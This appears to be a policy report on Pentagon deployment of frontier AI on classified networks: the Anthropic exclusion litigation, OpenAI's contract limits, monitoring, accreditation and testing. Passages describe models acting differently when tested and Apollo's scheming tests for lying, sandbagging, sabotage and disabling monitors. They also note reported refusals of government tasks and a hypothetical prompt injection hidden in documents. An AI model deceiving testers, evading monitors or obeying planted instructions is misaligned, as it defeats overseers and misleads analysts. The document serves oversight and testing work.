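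The Pentagon may also want to update models without their developers. In August 2025, it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the department needs rights that let it modify such systems with or without the contractor's participation. If it obtained such rights over a frontier model and had access to the weights, it could retrain the model itself. The developer might then not know how people use its model or how the model now behaves, and its safety tests would apply to a version no longer in use.

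### Is developer access a security risk?

The Pentagon's main objection to developer access is that a company that can change a model during an operation can also sabotage it. In a March 2026 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

The government was wrong to claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do so. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

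In general, though, the worry is reasonable. Any channel that a supplier uses to update software can also let an attacker in, even if the supplier means no harm. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many US agencies used. Reading prompts carries a separate risk, since prompts reveal what the military is interested in, and each additional reader is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

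These concerns apply more strongly to OpenAI's arrangement than to Claude Gov. A company that runs and updates filters on a live system could block a legitimate request at a critical moment, by malice or by mistake. Yet the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the same day it broke with Anthropic. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept considerable developer access from a supplier it trusted.

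When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under another statute, the majority was concerned with a different source of risk, the restrictions that Anthropic trains into each new version of Claude. Anthropic had responded to the Pentagon's fears by saying that it had no "kill switch", but the judges answered that the Pentagon could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court is likely to revisit the ruling.

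If the judges are right about where the danger lies, cutting off a developer's live access does little to remove it, because the developer, like every supplier, still trains its next model. The Pentagon protects itself by testing each new model and deciding whether to install it.

#### Cleared staff

Letting a few cleared employees of the developer read the logs would reduce but not eliminate the risk of leaks, and it would not prevent a compromised update. But a developer does not need the power to change a model to see how people use it. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores without being able to intervene. If cleared Anthropic staff could read those scores on the classified network, the company would learn something about misuse without gaining a new way to disrupt an operation.

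The Pentagon may still have reason not to let any outsider see even the scores from its most sensitive programmes. That is an argument for excluding those programmes, but a weaker one for denying developers access to the logs of routine work on a secret network.

#### Government-run monitoring

The government could also do the monitoring itself, with its own classifiers or the developer's, which would keep the prompts within the government. Officials could check things that a developer cannot easily see, such as who a user is, what their mission is and whether they had legal authority for a search. This may work better for catching an individual employee who misuses the model than anything a developer could do from outside.

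It would work much less well when the agency itself approves a use that the developer's policy forbids, because the agency would be checking its own decision. The classifiers would also be harder to improve, because developers do this by studying the cases that the classifiers missed, and the developer would not see those cases on a classified network. Officials could help by sending the developer monthly totals, such as the number of flagged prompts in each category, without the text. Even totals can be sensitive, since a sudden rise might reveal an operation, but officials could delay or round the figures. None of the published terms includes such an arrangement.

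### What other users lose

Classified use also deprives a developer of information that could protect its other customers. Suppose a foreign intelligence service hides instructions for AI models in a document that it expects American analysts to feed to one. If the instructions make Claude Gov omit something from a summary, they may also work on the public version of Claude. On a commercial service, Anthropic could find the exchange, build a classifier to catch similar documents and train its next model to resist them. On a classified network, it would hear about the attack only if someone noticed it and had permission to tell the company.

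Fixes are also slow to reach classified networks. When a developer discovers a flaw through its public service, it can often protect commercial users within days, but a copy of Claude Gov with the same flaw would keep it until the government approved a replacement.

A developer that cannot see how its model is used on a classified network probably loses little evidence of ordinary faults, because commercial services have far more users, and some of them will notice if the model miscounts dates or invents references. The more serious loss is evidence that commercial use rarely provides. By January 2026, the usage policy for Claude on Pentagon systems allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, all with fewer restrictions than commercial users faced. Government versions also often refuse fewer requests, so a developer cannot tell from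 its commercial logs how they handle requests that the commercial version would refuse. States able to attack a model in new ways also have good reason to try those attacks on military and intelligence users first.

Developers can make up for some of this by testing their models on realistic invented tasks or relying on customers to report problems. Anthropic says that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers gave it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Without the logs, Anthropic cannot tell whether the model worked very well or whether users did not notice its mistakes or could not report them.

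## Can a contract limit uses that the supplier cannot see?

A contract can forbid the military to use a model in certain ways, and officials acting in good faith will comply. But a supplier that cannot see how they use the model has to trust that they do. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop two such limits from its terms. OpenAI accepted terms that allow "all lawful purposes" and mostly restate existing law. Neither company has shown publicly that it could detect a breach, prove it and withstand the consequences of acting on it.

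### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

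Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. It objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it did not believe Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it feared Claude would collect more about Americans than the user intended, and it thought the law had not kept up with AI.

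The two sides negotiated by email for three months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike having to make that call.

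On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

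Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael messaged Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the two courts disagreed

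Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces, grew out of concern in 2010 about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems through their suppliers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives similar powers to agencies in general, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to exclusions under it. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

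| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Outcome for the Pentagon | Lost on 27 August 2026 | Won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the first definition, because the government could not explain how the company would sabotage a deployed model. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, because section 3252 does not authorise it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

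The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 Act much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings are compatible on the definitions.

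Lin and the majority also disagreed over free speech, which the different statutes do not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The majority saw no causal link. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges relied on the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. This timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but Michael's memo makes it hard to believe that the company's public statements played no part.

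The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, while the majority accepted notice afterwards because of the urgency.

Both disputes could continue for years. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. As of early December, no decision appears to be public. In California, the government had already appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

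### Training as a way to enforce a contract

The majority is concerned that Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude. Such training could let a supplier enforce limits on uses it cannot see. If Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for surveillance, it could train the next model to refuse such requests, without logs or network access.

The D.C. Circuit treated this as a real risk because Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The best-documented case, the refusals at the CDC, involved a commercial version of Claude, so it is weak support for a ban on Claude Gov. The Pentagon's tests of new models might catch such restrictions, but they can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual situations. Katsas raised this worry at the May hearing, saying that "the model is still unpredictable"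 (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), though this is true of every supplier's model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive, subversive acts because it appears in the 2018 Act beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk, and whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

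Her warning applies especially to OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs filters on the classified cloud, so it can enforce restrictions better than Anthropic could. If the Pentagon objected to those filters, the majority's definition would fit OpenAI more easily than it fitted Anthropic.

The 2018 Act also requires the secretary to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude, so this requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

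CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling exposes ordinary suppliers to the same treatment. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Supporters of the ruling can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had used "adversary" in the earlier law.

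### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

Opponents of supplier limits argue that the elected government should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can replace the president and Congress but have no say over who runs Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

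A further, practical argument is that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. Officers cannot easily plan around a term such as "mass surveillance", which has no settled meaning, if the supplier may later interpret it differently. With several suppliers, they would have to follow a different set of private rules for each model.

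Suppliers might also set limits that civil libertarians would not welcome. Another company might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or to monitor a foreign government that the company does business with. Anyone who thinks Anthropic should be able to impose its limits has to explain why that company should not be able to impose its own.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its limits were terms of sale, which the Pentagon was free to reject. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model that the buyer does not. If its tests suggest that the model will misidentify targets, refusing to supply it for autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's safety warning more than a political veto. This argument does not extend to Anthropic's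 view that surveillance law is out of date, because a developer has no special authority on what the law should be.

The word "lawful" also gives the Pentagon considerable room, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules. Its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is department policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress but must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

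The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere. It gives much weaker support to Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. It also depends on voters and legislators being able to find out how the military uses AI, which is difficult when the AI runs on classified networks. Limits set by the supplier would not solve that problem, because the supplier may not know more about those uses than voters do.

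### What OpenAI's published terms add to existing law

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement in February 2026 and additions on 2 March. The company says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Most of the published limits, however, apply only where the law or Pentagon policy already restricts the use.

| Limit | Does it go beyond existing rules? |
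|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No |
| No other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No |
| Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 | Not now, but it could if the Pentagon weakens the directive |
| Handling of private information in line with the Constitution, surveillance laws and Pentagon directives | No |
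| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added 2 March) | Probably, as regards purchased data |
| No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement (announced 2 March) | Yes, but OpenAI has not published a clause on it |

The term on purchased data is the most substantial addition. US agencies have bought Americans' location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and argued that this is legal. The new language bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans using such data. It would not clearly cover information about Americans that analysts come across while investigating foreigners. The limit begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only surveillance that is already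 illegal. The explicit mention of purchased data makes that argument harder, because there would be little reason to include it if the limit added nothing to existing law.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA is clearer, and OpenAI could check it more easily, because it depends on who the user is rather than what they intend. But OpenAI says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" this exclusion. The agreement also has a clause on "intelligence activities", which suggests that other parts of the Pentagon may use the models for intelligence work.

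OpenAI says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this for only one rule, Directive 3000.09, which it cites by the date of the 2023 version. That date could matter soon, because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The contract cites surveillance statutes by the year Congress passed them, such as "FISA Act of 1978", but Congress has amended that law many times. It also refers to "applicable" laws and directives, which could easily mean those in force when someone uses the model. Unless the unpublished text is more precise, it is doubtful that the contract holds any rule except the directive to its current version.

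Even a successful freeze would not enforce OpenAI's stated red line against directing autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not ban such weapons, and the contract forbids directing them only where some other rule requires human control. OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud, because it believes that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device. That makes such use harder, but a model in a data centre could still send instructions to a drone over a communications link.

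Anthropic's two limits were stricter as written, because they applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's advantage, if its description is accurate, is its technical controls.

### Detection, proof and remedy

To enforce a limit, a supplier has to find out about a breach, prove it to someone with the power to act, and have a remedy whose consequences it can bear.

Anthropic could learn of a breach only if someone told it. OpenAI says its classifiers and cleared staff can detect violations, but many of its contract terms depend on whether a use is legal, and the government's legal reasoning may be secret. A cleared engineer could therefore see exactly what an analyst asked for and still not know whether the request violated the contract.

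Given the same evidence, OpenAI would also find it harder than Anthropic to prove a breach. Anthropic would only have had to show that the Pentagon had used Claude for a forbidden purpose. Under most of its published terms, OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon had broken the law or its own policy, probably after government lawyers had approved the use. Plain limits like Anthropic's are easier to apply in a dispute, but Anthropic had no logs it could have used to start one.

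OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms. Many federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and OpenAI has not said whether its contract does. Anthropic could have withheld new models but could not have shut down existing copies. Google's reported terms, which give it no veto over lawful operations, look weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

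Anthropic's experience shows what a supplier may risk by insisting on limits. It estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including at least half of its revenue from Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These were Anthropic's own figures in a lawsuit, and Lin's temporary order in March limited the immediate damage. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

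The rulings have since reduced the damage that a similar refusal would probably do to a supplier. If both stand, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts under the 2018 Act, but it cannot use section 3252 to make contractors cut all their other ties with that supplier. A large developer could probably survive the exclusion, but it would still lose the Pentagon's business over a breach that it might be unable to describe to its own shareholders.

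A milder remedy would be easier to use. For example, a contract could let the supplier suspend one disputed use, or refer it to a cleared arbitrator whom both sides trust. OpenAI has published no such term. It says the Pentagon plans a working group with AI developers and cloud companies, but it describes the group as a forum for "ongoing dialogue" and mentions no power to settle disputes.

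## What does security accreditation test, and what does it leave untested?

Security accreditation tests whether a system protects the information on it. The official who accredits a classified system accepts the remaining risk of leaks, tampering and outages. Accreditation does not require anyone to show that the model's answers are true or that it does what users ask. Those questions are tested separately, and little about that testing is public. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test new models but do not appear to have published pass marks or results. The office that oversees the Pentagon's weapons testing lost about half of its civilian posts between May 2025 and January 2026.

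### The steps of accreditation

Staff first rate the system on three properties, which Congress defined in the same statute that defines national security systems. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction". Availability means people can reach the information when they need it. For each property, staff judge whether the harm from a failure would be low, moderate or high. A system that summarises intercepted messages would rate high for confidentiality, but perhaps only moderate for availability if analysts could manage without it for a day.

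The ratings determine which security controls the system needs. NIST, the US standards agency, keeps a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and optional additions, such as encrypting stored files or recording who opened them. Staff start with the set that matches the ratings, then add or remove controls to suit the system.

Assessors check the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the system, sometimes by trying to break in. They list the weaknesses they find, and the system's owner sets dates for fixing them.

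A senior official, known as the authorising official, then approves the system for operation, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Signing an approval makes one named person responsible for accepting the risk. Approvals have often lasted up to three years.

After approval, staff scan for newly discovered flaws, review logs and reassess the system if it changes significantly. In practice, replacing a language model counts as a significant change, at least for Claude, since the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it.

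### How the rulebooks fit together

FedRAMP applies these steps to commercial cloud services that hold unclassified government data. Its main purpose is to save effort by letting many agencies reuse one review of a service. The Pentagon's impact levels add requirements to FedRAMP's for more sensitive data.

Officials use Instruction 1253 from the Committee on National Security Systems to rate national security systems and determine which of NIST's controls to start from. Civilian agencies generally choose controls according to the highest of the three ratings. Instruction 1253 keeps the ratings separate, so a system can have strict controls on secrecy and lighter ones on availability.

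Intelligence Community Directive 503 covers the intelligence agencies' systems. It mostly sets out who may accept a risk and when one agency should accept another's accreditation instead of repeating the work.

A single model can fall under all four rulebooks. A cloud company would need FedRAMP approval and a Pentagon impact level to offer it on an unclassified service, controls from Instruction 1253 to offer it on a secret Pentagon network, and an authorisation under Directive 503 to offer it to an intelligence agency. But all four draw on NIST's catalogue, so assessors would ask much the same security questions each time.

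### What the Pentagon has changed since 2025

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, its version of this process. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old framework. The new process has five phases, from design to operation. The Pentagon complained that the old framework relied on "static checklists" and assessed systems at a single moment. It wants automated checks that run continuously.

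Continuous checks suit AI better than a review every three years, but only if they measure something relevant. A dashboard that shows whether every server has its latest security update does not measure whether a model's summaries are accurate. The Pentagon could add a measure of accuracy to the dashboard, but there is no public sign that the new process requires one.

Congress has also pushed for speed. The defence authorisation act for 2026 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. The policy must cover attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's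 restrictions. This brings some model behaviour into security review, but mainly behaviour that an attacker causes.

### A failure that accreditation misses

Suppose an analyst on a top-secret network asks a model to summarise forty reports about a foreign missile programme. The model writes that a second source confirms the delivery date and gives a plausible report number, but no such report exists. The analyst had permission to use the model, the model had permission to read the files, and no attacker was involved.

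| Control | What it checks | Would it catch the invented source? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Whether the user and the model may open the files | No, both had permission |
| Encryption and network barriers | Whether outsiders can read or remove data | No, nothing left the network |
| File and model integrity checks | Whether someone has altered the files or weights | No, nobody had |
| Malware and vulnerability scans | Whether the software contains malicious code or known flaws | No |
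| Service monitoring | Whether the system is running | No, the model answered promptly |
| Audit log | Who used the model, and perhaps which files it opened | Not by itself, but an investigator could use it afterwards |
| Output validation | Whether the output has the expected content | Only if someone designs a check for it |

The last two controls, logging and output validation, come closest. If the log lists the files the model opened, an investigator can see that the second source was not among them, but only after someone suspects a problem. NIST's catalogue includes output validation, but even its strictest standard set of controls does not. An engineer could use it to compare every report number in a summary with the agency's database. This would catch an invented number but not a misreading of a real report.

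An invented source probably doesn't count as a failure of integrity in the legal sense, because nobody has improperly changed or destroyed information. The forty reports are intact. Once the analyst saves the summary, the integrity controls protect the false sentence from tampering along with the true ones.

Other safeguards may be better at catching a made-up reference. Intelligence agencies have sourcing rules for the analysis they circulate, and a reviewer who looks up the reference will find that it doesn't exist. But a summary that an analyst uses only as working notes may never reach a reviewer. The White House has also withdrawn the 2024 rule that would have required a warning on reports based solely on AI output.

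An authorising official can ask how often the model invents sources and refuse approval if the answer is unsatisfactory, but the standard controls do not require the official to ask.

### Who tests how the model behaves?

The Pentagon has long had separate tests for whether equipment works and whether it is secure. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary users try it in realistic conditions. For the missile summary, a developmental test might measure how often the model invents sources on a fixed set of documents, and an operational test would show whether analysts under time pressure notice the invented sources.

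NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, similarly distinguishes security from reliability. It defines "AI security" by confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also requires AI to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The memorandum ordered standard testing methods, which were due in early October, but none appears to be public as of early December.

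The best public evidence that behavioural testing already happens comes from Anthropic's California lawsuit. According to an account in that case, cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model on realistic prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluation and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

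The account comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to make the testing sound thorough. But the court included it among the undisputed facts of the case.

The quality of the tests is much harder to judge. The public does not know how many prompts the testers use, which tasks they cover, how many errors a model may make and still pass, or whether any Claude model has ever failed. It is also unclear from the court's description whether testers look for deception as well as mistakes. The public knows even less about the tests for other companies' models on classified networks.

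### Cuts at the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed forces' weapons testing and reports on whether the weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 staff before the order, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

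The office has since regained some posts. It had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The unit that assesses cybersecurity went from ten positions to five, then back up to nine. The unit for land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 positions to four and has regained only one.

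The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. Staff told GAO that they individually had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff have a stake in opposing cuts to their own office, but GAO also concluded that the office had less capacity for oversight.

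The office also gave up some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified work. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of classified programmes.

These findings concern weapons and do not show that anyone cancelled a test of a frontier model. A language model that the Pentagon buys as a service may never have been on the office's list. The cuts matter for AI because the office is the Pentagon's established source of independent operational testing, and it now has less capacity to take on an unfamiliar technology. Congress has protected one part of this work by barring the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber testing teams without certifying its reasons to legislators.

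### Thirty days and the Barrier Removal Board

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to get the latest models to users "within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The Department of War (2026) lists security authorisations and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate.

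The strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, so laws such as the one requiring operational testing of major weapons before full production still apply. But much of the detail of accreditation and testing is in Pentagon instructions, which the board could presumably waive. No list of its waivers appears to be public.

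In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also calls for faster "reciprocity", in which one official accepts a security approval that another has already given. Reusing approvals is sensible for security, since a server stays encrypted whoever uses it, but it would be riskier for model behaviour, because a model that summarises travel policy well may do badly with intercepted messages.

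Thirty days would be a large change. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified portal on 9 February 2026. ChatGPT became available there on 31 August, 203 days later, after what Tucker describes as months of security testing. Adding a new supplier takes longer than updating an existing model, and some of the delay may have had other causes. Still, the Pentagon would have to automate or drop many steps to do the same work in a month, and classified networks usually require more steps.

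The strategy does require one measure of model behaviour, in the form of benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, so that models give "objectively truthful responses". A broad benchmark of truthfulness might test whether models invent sources. But Hegseth presented objectivity as a defence against ideological "tuning", and the strategy does not define it further.

### What Congress requires in the 2026 act

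The Pentagon lacks a common way to assess AI models. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires it to set up a team to write a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing procedures and security. The team was due by 1 June 2026, the framework is due a year later, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. It is not publicly clear whether the team exists yet.

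If the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day target, it could replace its models many times before that last deadline. A single assessment would soon be out of date, so the framework will be useful only if officials can apply it quickly to each new model.

The act's definition of a major AI system also leaves gaps. The system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other Pentagon work, and be connected to an information system that is rated high-impact or that would cause serious harm "if compromised". A model with 200 users in a highly secret programme would not count, even if they used it to choose targets. Like accreditation, the harm test considers only what would happen if someone compromised the system, so it misses harm caused by the model's own errors.

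The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who leads the new team, is responsible both for assessing models and for delivering them within 30 days. These duties conflict, because an official with both may find it difficult to fail a popular model.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* covers intelligence agencies separately. It requires testing standards "in proportion to risk", including for accuracy-related qualities such as performance and trustworthiness, but sets no deadline for them. It also requires secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them. It applies intelligence AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models on classified systems. Its examples of common uses are translation and recognising objects in images.

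Proposals in Congress for further rules differ in their aims. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a set of proposals for the 2027 act, includes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan Senate bill from October would instead add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

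### How much can a clean test prove?

Even if the Pentagon published its results, a test in which a model never failed would not prove that its failure rate is zero. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 prompts, chosen at random from the work it will do, and it never invents a source. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>.

Testers usually want to know the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. If they set the chance of a clean test at 5%, the sum is:

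(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which means the test had at least a 95% chance of catching a model that failed more often than that. The real rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. At 0.3%, the model would invent about 3,000 sources in a million uses. Ten thousand analysts making five requests a day each would reach a million uses in twenty working days.

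The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean prompts. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses would therefore take about 300,000 prompts without a failure. If one failure turned up in the original 1,000, the bound would rise to about 0.47%.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real requests involve fragments of intercepted speech, which the testers left out, and the model invents a source in 10% of those cases. Even if it never failed on anything else, it could pass the 1,000-prompt test without an error and still fail 5,000 times in a million uses. Agencies can reduce this problem by testing on real classified material, but analysts will also find new uses for a model after it arrives.

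Testers must also recognise failures. An invented report number looks like a real one, so someone has to look it up. If testers catch only half of the invented numbers, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. A thousand prompts that are slight variations on fifty questions also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and a model that is careful only during tests could pass any number of them. Adding more prompts would make the bound look tighter without making it more accurate for real use. Testers would have to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work, or monitor the model after deployment.

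A deployed version of Claude does not change, so its test results still apply to the model in use, but they do not carry over to its replacement.

### Apollo's proposal for behavioural tests

Pistillo and Stix, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed in 2025 how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could test for behaviour that accreditation does not cover. They focus on "scheming", in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. Among other things, testers would check whether a model lies, deliberately underperforms, sabotages a task, gains access it should not have, or tries to disable the tools that monitor it.

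They also want agencies to test the safeguards around the model, which is useful because, as they acknowledge, no test can guarantee that the model itself is reliable. In these "control evaluations", testers assume that a harmful model has gone undetected and try to defeat the measures meant to contain it, such as human approval for important actions.

The tests would fit into the Pentagon's two existing stages of testing. Testers would begin in a closed environment during developmental testing, then repeat the work in realistic conditions during operational testing, starting with unclassified information and tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as automating documents. If the model showed worrying behaviour, it would go back to the developmental testers for closer study.

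Before any of this testing, agencies would write down the failure rate they could accept for each use, so that officials could not decide after a disappointing result that it was good enough. Testers could also use these rates to estimate roughly how many prompts they need. Pistillo and Stix warn that researchers cannot yet set a precise safe threshold for scheming, so they see the rates as a way to identify clearly intolerable results. In the meantime, they suggest that agencies require success in these tests before moving from a prototype agreement to a full production contract.

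The proposal might not catch the invented source. A model that makes up a report number is usually making a mistake rather than carrying out a hidden plan, so a test for deliberate lying could miss it. Ordinary errors are also likely to be much more common than deliberate lies. Setting failure rates in advance would work for both, and would be easier for ordinary errors because testers can check a source against a database.

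### The case for speed

Defenders of the current process can reply that accreditation was never meant to judge how a model behaves. An official who approves a spreadsheet program does not check the calculations people do with it. Network security specialists have no particular skill in judging intelligence analysis, and making them responsible for it could slow every approval without making a model's summaries more accurate.

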